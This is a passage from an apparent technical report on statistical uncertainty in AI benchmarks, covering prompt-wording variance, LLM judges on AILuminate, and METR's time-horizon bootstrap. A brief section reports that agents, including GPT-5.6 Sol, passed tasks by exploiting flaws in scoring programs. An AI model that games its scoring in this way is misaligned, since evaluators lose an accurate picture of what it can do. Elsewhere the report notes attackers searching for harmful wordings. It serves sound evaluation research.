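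In *IMMBA*, Di Oliveira, Brom and Weigang (2025) compare prompt wording with other influences on a score. They tested five language models on assigning customs codes to goods described in Brazilian invoices, and human raters scored the responses from 0 to 10. Their mixed model has fixed effects for the language model, the sampling settings and the method of retrieving background documents, plus a random effect for the prompt. They fit it to 1,000 bootstrap samples to get an interval for each component of the variance. Prompt wording accounted for 7.2% of the variance and the fixed effects for 23.2%, while about 70% was unexplained.

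The 7.2% is hard to interpret. The mixed model has no separate term for the goods, so if some are harder to classify than others, that variation ends up in the prompt component or the remainder. Di Oliveira and colleagues also say that they draw bootstrap samples from the dataset, but not whether they keep each prompt's responses together, as a cluster bootstrap would. If they do not, the narrower intervals they cite as a benefit of the bootstrap may be too narrow.

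### Which wordings count

The evaluator has to choose the population of wordings that each of these methods describes. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that their method replaces the problem of choosing one prompt with that of choosing a set of prompts.

The choice of templates can change a quantile even if the model stays the same. Suppose 90 of 100 templates are clean and score 80%, while the other 10 contain typos and score 70%. The 5% quantile is then 70%. If only 4 contained typos, it would be 80%.

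For a public chatbot, the most relevant population is usually the wordings its users type, including typos. The evaluator can sample these from real conversations, but people who write differently may also ask for different things. Machine paraphrases take less work to collect but are probably too easy. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, paraphrasing hardly lowered any model's scores except GPT-5's, and it sometimes raised those of the open models. They suggest that a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language, or that models may perform better on text written by a model.

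A large set of prompts can also be less varied than its size suggests. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in four sets of attacks on language models by similarity of meaning. They estimate that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. A hundred paraphrases from one generator could have the same problem, in addition to the larger standard error from applying the same templates to every question.

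An average over ordinary paraphrases is a poor measure of the risk from attackers, because they search for the wording that works. If paraphrases of harmful requests get unsafe answers 1% of the time on average, up to 2% of the paraphrases could still get unsafe answers at least half the time. If one wording in a thousand exposes a weakness, a test of 100 random paraphrases would miss it about 90% of the time, while an attacker can keep trying. The average gives no bound for rewrites unlike anything in the paraphrase population, such as a request in code.

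### Bad prompts or brittle models?

Messing tested language models on MMLU with four equivalent wordings, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses broke off early. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. If the other components stayed the same, the variance from wording would then be about 80 times as large.

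Messing excluded the fifth wording under a rule that all versions of a prompt must keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The rule is sensible, since an unfinished response is weak evidence of whether the model knew the answer. But evaluators should apply such a rule before they see the scores, or they could drop any wording that makes a model look unstable.

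The example supports the view that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artefact of bad prompts and rigid grading programs. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) examines a related explanation, that prompts are *underspecified*. If a prompt asks a model to classify a review without listing the permitted labels, the model has to infer which labels to use, and small changes in wording may change what it infers. Haase and colleagues' finding that minor prompt variations hardly affected originality also fits this view.

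Other evidence suggests that the models themselves are sensitive to wording. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos lowered accuracy by several points even though the questions remained answerable and the requested answer format stayed the same. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering only slightly reduced the average accuracy drop across three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

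A bad wording should hurt every model. Maia Polo and colleagues measured how far their 15 models agreed on which templates were best, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement was not much above 0.25 in any MMLU subject. This suggests that bad wording isn't the main reason scores differ between templates, but the evidence is limited because a grading program can fail on one model's style of answer and not another's, and because rankings of nearly equal templates are mostly noise.

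The artefact explanation is most convincing for very large gaps. When a change of format lowers a model's score by dozens of points, the evaluator should read some of the failed responses before drawing any conclusion about the model. The artefact explanation doesn't account for the smaller losses from typos, which look like a real weakness, although measuring them properly would require repeated runs of each prompt. Even a grading artefact can matter to some users, such as a company whose software accepts only a single letter and would reject a correct answer written as a full sentence.

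## AILuminate: when the choice of judge dominates the error

Safety tests lack the answer key that lets a program grade MMLU with few errors, so developers often use another language model as the judge. In a study of the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing found that the choice of judge added more uncertainty to the average score than the answers, the wording of the judge's instructions or chance did.

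The industry consortium MLCommons publishes AILuminate and also funded Messing's work. The official test uses 12,000 private prompts in 12 hazard categories. A fixed ensemble of evaluator models flags unsafe answers. A chatbot's grade, from Poor to Excellent, depends on how its rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference model's.

Messing's experiment was much smaller. He took 141 answers that four chatbots had given to 36 AILuminate prompts, and had three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Each judge marked every answer eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, giving 50,760 verdicts in total. About 94% of them were "safe". Because these judges replaced AILuminate's own ensemble, the results don't measure the error in AILuminate's official grades.

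### Generalizability theory

Messing calls his framework *total evaluation error*. It applies *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book and for which Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard reference. The theory suits essay exams, where a mark depends on the pupil, the question and the marker. It has two steps:

1. In a *generalizability study*, the researcher runs a pilot in which every marker grades every essay, and estimates a variance component for each source of variation and for their interactions.
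2. In a *design study*, the researcher puts those components into a formula to project the error of other designs, such as one with twice as many essays or one more marker.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, teaches the same two steps. With N answers, J wordings of the judge's instructions and K judges, a short form of the formula is

Var(mean) = answers/N + wordings/J + judges/K + (answers × judges)/(N × K) + (wordings × judges)/(J × K) + remainder

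where each name stands for a variance component. The judge component comes from differences in overall leniency. The answer-by-judge component comes from disagreements about particular answers, as when one judge objects to a chemistry explanation that another accepts. The wording-by-judge component is there because the same change of instructions can make one judge stricter and another more lenient. The remainder covers smaller interactions and the noise between repeated verdicts.

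Messing's estimate of the mean has a variance of 0.000354, which is a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. He gives each source's share of that variance, and from the shares one can work back to the components:

| Source | Component | Divisor | Share of the variance of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | 0.0005 | 3 | 43.8% |
| Answers within a hazard category | 0.0104 | 141 | 20.8% |
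| Answers × judges | 0.0250 | 423 | 16.7% |
| Wordings × judges | 0.0007 | 15 | 12.4% |
| Wordings | below 0.00001 | 5 | under 0.5% |
| Remainder | | | about 6% |

The three sources that involve judges make up 73% of the variance of the mean. Differences in the judges' overall leniency account for only 0.8% of the variance of a single verdict, but the formula divides that variance by only three. Noise between repeated verdicts accounts for 21% of the variance of a single verdict but less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean, because it is averaged over 50,760 verdicts.

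### Why more answers don't help

If a judge's pass rate is two percentage points higher than a typical judge's, grading more answers does not reduce the gap. This is why the judge component in the formula is not divided by N.

The components above show how this affects a test with one judge and one wording. The table's naive standard error treats the verdicts as independent and ignores the judge. The last column assumes that the evaluator picked the judge and wording at random and that their effects are normally distributed.

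| Answers | Naive standard error (points) | Full standard error (points) | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 141 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 69% |
| 1,410 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 28% |
| 12,000 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 10% |

With 12,000 answers, the size of AILuminate's official set, the naive interval is less than one point wide and nearly always misses.

Messing shows the same effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Three judge models scored 4,676 of these matches under five wordings. In a simulation based on the results, the coverage of naive 95% intervals fell as the number of matches grew. It was 78% at 2,000 matches, which means the true standard error was about 1.6 times the naive one. Intervals that included the judge and wording components kept their 95% coverage.

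Messing also ran an artificial simulation in which coverage dropped from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. It is useful mainly for showing which omissions lower coverage. Modelling the wordings raised coverage to 52%, modelling the judges as well raised it to 84%, and including temperature in the model brought it to 95%. But Messing had set the three effects to similar sizes so that each step would be visible on a chart. In his real data, the judges matter far more than the wordings.

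Developers can exploit this kind of error when a leaderboard uses one judge and one wording. They can submit many variants of a model and publish the score of the one that happens to suit that judge. Messing estimates that using several judges and wordings reduces the potential for such gaming by roughly 43%.

### What each design costs

The design study compares the precision of other designs with their cost in judge calls. Moving from one judge and one wording to three of each cuts the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full set of three judges, five wordings and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduces the standard error by only about another 5%. The two designs with three calls per answer in this table are not Messing's, but they follow approximately from his components:

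| Judges | Wordings | Repeats | Calls per answer | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 120 | 1.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the two extra judges. Wording has almost no effect on average, but extra wordings still help a little because the effect of each wording varies by judge.

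An evaluator can find this out with far fewer than 50,000 verdicts. Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 answers, three wordings, two judges and three repeats, or about 540 calls. In his simulations, the design study identified the most useful change 98% of the time when the statistical model was correct. Its estimates of the components are rougher. With two judges, for example, the estimate of how much judges differ in leniency is based on a single gap between two averages.

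The savings also depend on the benchmark. On MMLU, where the questions were the main source of error, an evaluator should buy more questions.

### Grades and rankings

The formula applies to an absolute claim, such as "at least 90% of this chatbot's answers are safe". Generalizability theory treats rankings separately. If the same judge grades two chatbots, its overall leniency raises both scores and cancels out of the difference between them, just as question difficulty does in a paired comparison. If the judge tends to favour one chatbot, that bias still affects the difference.

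AILuminate grades a chatbot by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference model. If the same evaluators judge both, some of their leniency should cancel. Messing says that Chatbot Arena's rankings call for the relative calculation and AILuminate's grades for the absolute one, but this makes the claim about AILuminate doubtful. The 43.8% probably overstates how much the choice of judge would affect such a grade, though it applies in full to the percentage of safe answers.

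### What three judges can show

Even for the percentage, the size of the judge component is very uncertain. The three judges' averages have a sample standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the judges were a random sample from a normally distributed population, the population's standard deviation could plausibly be anything from 1.4 to 17 points. But the judges, three general-purpose models from three companies and none newer than 2025, aren't a random sample, and nobody has defined the population they might represent.

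Messing's model formally avoids the problem by treating the judges as fixed. The estimand is then the average verdict of these three judges, just as benchmark accuracy refers to a fixed set of questions. But if so, the judges' differences in leniency are part of the estimand and cause no error, so the 43.8% should be left out of the standard error, which would then be 1.4 points. The 95% interval would be the mean plus or minus 2.8 points.

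Messing keeps the judge component and reports plus or minus 3.7 points. That interval makes sense only if other judges might have done the grading, and in that case it is too narrow. He divides the judges' squared deviations by three, which is right for a complete set of judges, but a sample of three calls for dividing by two. He also uses the multiplier 1.96, which assumes that the components are estimated precisely. Correcting both widens the interval to about plus or minus 5 points. Messing acknowledges that intervals from his standard formula contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when a design has few wordings or judges. In that case he recommends a *parametric bootstrap*, which simulates new data from the fitted model.

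The answers have a similar problem, because all 141 respond to just 36 prompts, and a prompt that is unusually hard to handle safely can affect four answers at once. The formula treats them as independent draws within their hazard categories, so it probably understates the answer component's contribution. The answers also come from four chatbots, so the 94% isn't the safety rate of any one of them. The experiment did not measure how much a chatbot's answers would vary if it were given the same prompt again.

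The shares depend on the statistical model too. Disagreement about particular answers makes up 44% of the variance of a single verdict when Messing analyses the verdicts as zeros and ones. It makes up 87% on a log-odds scale, which is better suited to a rate as high as 94%. The components rank in the same order on both scales, but their shares have also changed between versions of the paper. The experiment is good evidence for using more than one judge, but much weaker evidence about how wide the interval should be.

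Using better models as judges did not remove the disagreement. Messing repeated the analysis with three leading commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check whether the original judges had disagreed because Claude Haiku 4.5 was weaker than the other two. The new judges disagreed about particular answers more than the original ones had.

### Accurate judges that shift the score

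A larger comparison of judges seems at first to contradict this. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) conclude that most judges are reliable on average. They gave ten reasoning models the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and asked them to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each question correctly. They tested each model with three levels of detail in its instructions and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 judge designs. On average, the judges graded 96.5% of the answers correctly, and the worst design graded 92.7% correctly. Reducing the reasoning effort made no difference.

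But judges with similar accuracy made different kinds of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency averaged 81.3% with the shortest instructions and 52.4% with the longest. Switching to another model changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points.

Those shifts are shares of a small number of errors, so they move the measured score much less. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes 21 errors on 600 answers. If 81% of those errors are lenient, the judge accepts 17 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, which raises the measured score by about 2.2 points. If 52% are lenient, the two kinds of error nearly cancel and the score rises by only 0.2 points. A 56-point change in the lenient share would move the score by about 4 points.

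The two studies are therefore consistent. The pass rates of Messing's judges also differed by only a few points. A shift of two or three points hardly affects a single verdict, but it can be the largest error in an average over thousands of verdicts.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same kind of disagreement about particular answers. When two designs differed only in the model, they gave different verdicts on 4.1% of all answers but on 36.5% of the 47 most ambiguous ones. Judges were also less consistent when rating the toxicity of sentences, a more subjective task on which human raters agreed less too. On that task, changing only the rating scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Deciding whether an answer is safe is probably closer to rating toxicity than to checking an exam answer against a key.

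They recommend combining two or three models as judges. Averaging the scores of three judges reduced the average deviation from human toxicity ratings by 35%. If the judges' errors were independent and centred on zero, the reduction would be about 42%, so the judges probably share some of their error. An evaluator can also model the graders directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute does this with Bayesian regression models that assess the automatic graders and the model they are scoring at the same time.

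### Judges that agree and are wrong

Averaging over judges does not remove an error they all make. If all three judges accept dangerous instructions embedded in a story, the judge component will be small and the interval narrow, but the safety rate will still be too high. Messing states that his projections concern precision, not accuracy.

The 96.5% accuracy figure has this weakness. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 54 of the 60 designs agreed on it, and settled only the other 47 answers by hand. An error that nearly every judge made would therefore count as correct. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this weakens their findings on accuracy.

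Checking the judges against people is better, but high agreement isn't enough. Arawjo simulated researchers who compare two or more conditions using a judge's scores, and found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters. This is probably because noise in a judge's scores hides its bias. Suppose a judge slightly prefers long answers and one of two chatbots writes longer ones. If the judge's scores are otherwise erratic, a significance test will probably miss the resulting gap, but if they are precise, the test will detect it and the researcher will mistake it for a difference in quality.

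Arawjo also gives an example with a real judge whose agreement with human raters counted as "substantial". The researchers in the scenario combine several judges, keep a separate validation set and have two people score a random subset of the items. They still get a false result that looks highly significant. To avoid it, they also have to use the human scores to estimate the judge's bias and correct the result for it.

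## METR's time horizons: resampling task families, tasks and attempts

Most of the metrics so far are averages, but METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calculates its best-known metric from a fitted curve. An AI agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it. Agents usually finish much faster than humans, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. METR uses a hierarchical bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty of each horizon.

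### From attempts to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the metric with a suite of 170 tasks. The version that METR released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, and none takes more than 30 hours. The estimate for one agent goes like this:

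1. Time some humans. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If nobody has tried a task or nobody has succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.
2. Run the agent on every task several times, usually six to eight, and score each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Weight the tasks. Similar tasks form a family, and each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single-task family, not 16 times as much.
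4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of length t.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the weighted results most likely, separately for each agent. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 60 minutes and β at 0.86, the predicted success rate is 80% on 12-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

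An agent with a 50% success rate could be solving half the tasks every time or every task half the time. Agents fall between these extremes, according to METR's web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

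### What each level of the bootstrap stands for

The bootstrap repeats the whole estimate on resampled data:

1. Draw as many task families as the suite has (about 80), with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw as many tasks as it has, with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw as many attempts as the agent made, with replacement.
4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.
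5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, 10,000 times in the original paper, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the horizons.

Resampling task families represents the other kinds of work METR might have written tasks about, and resampling tasks represents the other tasks it might have written of the same kind. Both capture input variation, while resampling attempts captures answer noise. The interval therefore describes how the time horizon might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, unlike Terminal-Bench's published intervals, which describe repeated tries at the same tasks. As in the refusal test, resampling below the top level counts some of the noise more than once, which tends to make the interval too wide.

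The interval is also too wide for judging how much a rerun alone would change the result. When METR moved to new evaluation software, it reran five AI models on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78. All the new horizons were inside the old intervals, but METR points out that those intervals overstate the variation between runs, because they also allow for different tasks.

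### Why the upper end is so far away

The intervals grow as the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks:

| AI model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 289 minutes | 110–1,268 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
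| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | January 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The figures for the first two models come from METR's January release, before it corrected a mistake in the fit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the latest models can already do nearly all of its tasks.

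A small calculation shows why this mainly affects the upper end. Suppose a fitted curve gives an agent an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks. The 50% horizon then depends on its success rate on eight-hour tasks:

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 5 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 19 hours |
| 70% | 210 hours |

A success rate on the longest tasks that is 10 percentage points below 50% shortens the horizon by three hours, while one 20 points above 50% lengthens it by about 200 hours. A high success rate on these tasks makes the curve so flat that it crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any in the suite.

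Such differences can easily arise by chance when there are few long tasks. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. If an agent always solves half of them and always fails the other half, its success rate on them has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across resamples. With the 31 long tasks in the January suite, the standard deviation is 9 points. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval accordingly fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

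A handful of tasks can still change the result a lot. Prompts and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public. In a METR analysis by Alexander Barry (2026), leaving these out lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a group of five eight-hour research tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

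The upper ends for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are well beyond 30 hours, so they depend on extending the curve past the data. METR added a warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

### Comparing two models

Comparisons between agents can still be useful when the intervals are wide, because every agent attempts the same tasks. If METR happened to write tasks that are easy for AI models, all the horizons would be too long. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are therefore highly correlated between models.

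On the January suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes that overlaps most of Opus 4.5's. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two models would be 0.8 standard errors if their errors were independent, and about 2.5 if the errors had a correlation of 0.9, because correlated errors partly cancel in the difference, as they do in a paired comparison on a benchmark.

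Readers can't work out the correlation from the published intervals because METR resamples separately for each model. To find out whether one model is ahead, an analyst could resample METR's public data, using the same draw of families and tasks for both models, and each time refit both curves and record the ratio of the horizons. Thomas Kwa, one of the main authors of the original paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that the error bars for relative comparisons are "a bit smaller", which suggests a more modest gain than in this example.

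Shared errors also matter less for the trend over time. If every estimated horizon were twice its true length, the estimated date at which models reached any given horizon would change, but the estimated doubling time would not. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. Relative to the estimate, this interval is much narrower than the one for any recent model's horizon.

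The trend still depends on which tasks are in the suite. With the January tasks, the horizons of two early GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The bootstrap can't account for that difference because it draws only from the tasks already in the suite.

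### Errors that stay the same in every resample

Every resample uses the same human times, curve and scoring rules. If one of these is wrong, the whole interval moves with the estimate. Several people have measured how much such choices matter:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting the regularisation mistake | Down by up to 20% for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
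| Limiting human times to 8 hours | Down by 10–15% for recent models |
| Correcting for random errors in human times | Down by perhaps 30% for the latest models |
| Counting failed human attempts | Up by 28–47% |

*Regularisation* is a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fitted curve. Until March 2026, METR's fit included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. The same penalty applied in all 10,000 resamples, so the bootstrap could not reveal the mistake.

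The choice of curve has a similar effect. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail these too. A failure to which the curve assigns a probability of one in a thousand lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure with a probability of one in two. The best fit is therefore a shallower curve, which gives failures on short tasks a higher probability. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

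Barry tried several alternatives, including curves that never reach 100% and curves with no fixed formula. METR's curve with one slope shared by all AI models most accurately predicted results on task families left out of the fit, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

### How well METR knows the human times

The human times are a larger problem. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January suite have measured times, and the other 26 have estimates. Barry found that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of it.

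Random errors of this size can bias the horizon, because the tasks recorded as longest are likely to include many whose length METR overestimated. To gauge the effect, Barry used a method called SIMEX:

1. Add more random error to the human times and refit the curve.
2. Repeat this with different amounts of added error to see how the horizon changes.
3. Extend the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error at all.

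For Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The last step extrapolates a noisy trend beyond the range of the data. Adding about as much error as the times already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic error in the human completion times. Allowing for random error made the confidence intervals only 14% wider, because errors in different tasks partly cancel. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Hiring slower people for every task, for example, would make all the tasks look longer.

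ErnestScribbler's analysis also includes failed human attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours, so counting failures raises the estimated task lengths and therefore the horizons. METR leaves failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to harder tasks, which might change the doubling time more.

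A time horizon depends partly on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the maintainers of a software project on the same small set of jobs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An AI model's horizon would be far shorter if METR expressed it in maintainers' time. Both choices are valid, but they define different estimands. METR's is based on the time taken by people who know little about the particular project, such as new employees.

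### When an agent cheats

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring program. Before publishing a horizon, METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for such attempts, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating.

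The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of Opus 4.6's bootstrap interval is about 12 times its lower end. Scoring cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure whether the agent did the work as intended, but an agent that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Running more attempts would not settle how to count those that involved cheating.

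Barry concludes that estimates generally stay within METR's intervals under reasonable changes to the statistical analysis, and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. That seems right for the changes he tested. But the intervals were not designed to cover those changes, so it is partly luck that they are wide enough. They are not wide enough for the scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol.

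### The statistical re-examination of October 2026

Barry's alternative curves mostly affect the estimates for the strongest models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and found a different problem with the curve, which mostly affects the estimates for older models.

When fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that converts human time into difficulty. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 25-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 3-minute ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases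 and look the same on METR's chart.

The new method substantially changed the horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. To test the method, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. It did better than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 accuracy measures. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling the models.

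They also checked METR's assumption that repeated attempts are independent once the length of the task is known. If that were true, the attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of model-task pairs, but this happens in 83% of them. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some models are better at particular tasks than their overall ability suggests.

METR's bootstrap draws whole families and tasks before it draws attempts, so the dependence between attempts does not make its intervals too narrow. One of Nguyen and Fithian's two statistical models represents this dependence directly. It gives each task its own difficulty and uses a beta-binomial distribution for the attempts, as in the refusal test.

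That statistical model also gives each AI model an ability score before any conversion into human time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's numbers may measure ability well even where the conversion into minutes is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep regions, which a straight-line assumption would hide.

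### The dispute over 80% horizons

An earlier objection is also based on differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results with a Bayesian model and argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long.

Moss distinguishes two definitions of the 80% horizon. The *typical* horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The *marginal* horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, but a 97% chance on the easier half of tasks of that length and a 35% chance on the harder half. It will succeed on only 66% of randomly chosen tasks of that length. Reaching 80% requires shorter tasks, so the marginal horizon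 is shorter than the typical one. At 50%, the two definitions agree because the easier and harder tasks balance.

Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that METR was reporting roughly the typical horizon, but that someone about to give an AI model a random task needs the marginal one.

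Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to results from both hard and easy tasks at each length. Variation in difficulty makes the fitted curve shallower, which already shortens the 80% horizon. Barry had also built a Bayesian version for METR, and its marginal 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as the published ones. He suggested that Moss had overestimated the variation in difficulty by combining tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times. An error in a task's estimated time makes the task look unusually hard or easy.

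Moss accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as the typical horizon, but doubted that it was the marginal horizon either. Moss and Barry agree, rightly, that the marginal horizon is the useful one. But the evidence that METR's figure is overstated tenfold is weak. In Barry's later analysis, fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, and correcting for errors in the human times would raise them by perhaps another 20%. Leaving out the public tasks lowered most of them, but by far less than a factor of ten.

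METR puts less weight on the 80% horizon. Kwa notes that the curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate. Better performance on tasks that a model usually fails can even lower its 80% horizon. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If mistakes in the tasks made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

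### METR's own limits and the newer suite

Kwa is also cautious about the 50% horizon. In his note for METR, he said he could not tell whether Opus 4.5's horizon, originally estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He considers the long-run growth rate the important result and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

He also warns against applying the horizons to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. METR's software tasks are self-contained, and a program can grade them. AI developers train their models extensively on such tasks, so the models may do better on them than on similar software work that is hard to grade. The bootstrap doesn't allow for this difference, because the suite contains no tasks that only a person could judge.

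METR has since begun to change that. On 20 November 2026 it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the earlier suite. In one task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

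Longer tasks should lower the upper ends of the intervals if the strongest models fail some of them. But METR has found it hard to time people even on eight-hour tasks, so errors in the human times could matter more. When staff decide whether work is useful, their judgments also vary, and resampling families, tasks and attempts does not measure that variation.

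## Small agent evaluations: multilevel Bayesian models against the bootstrap

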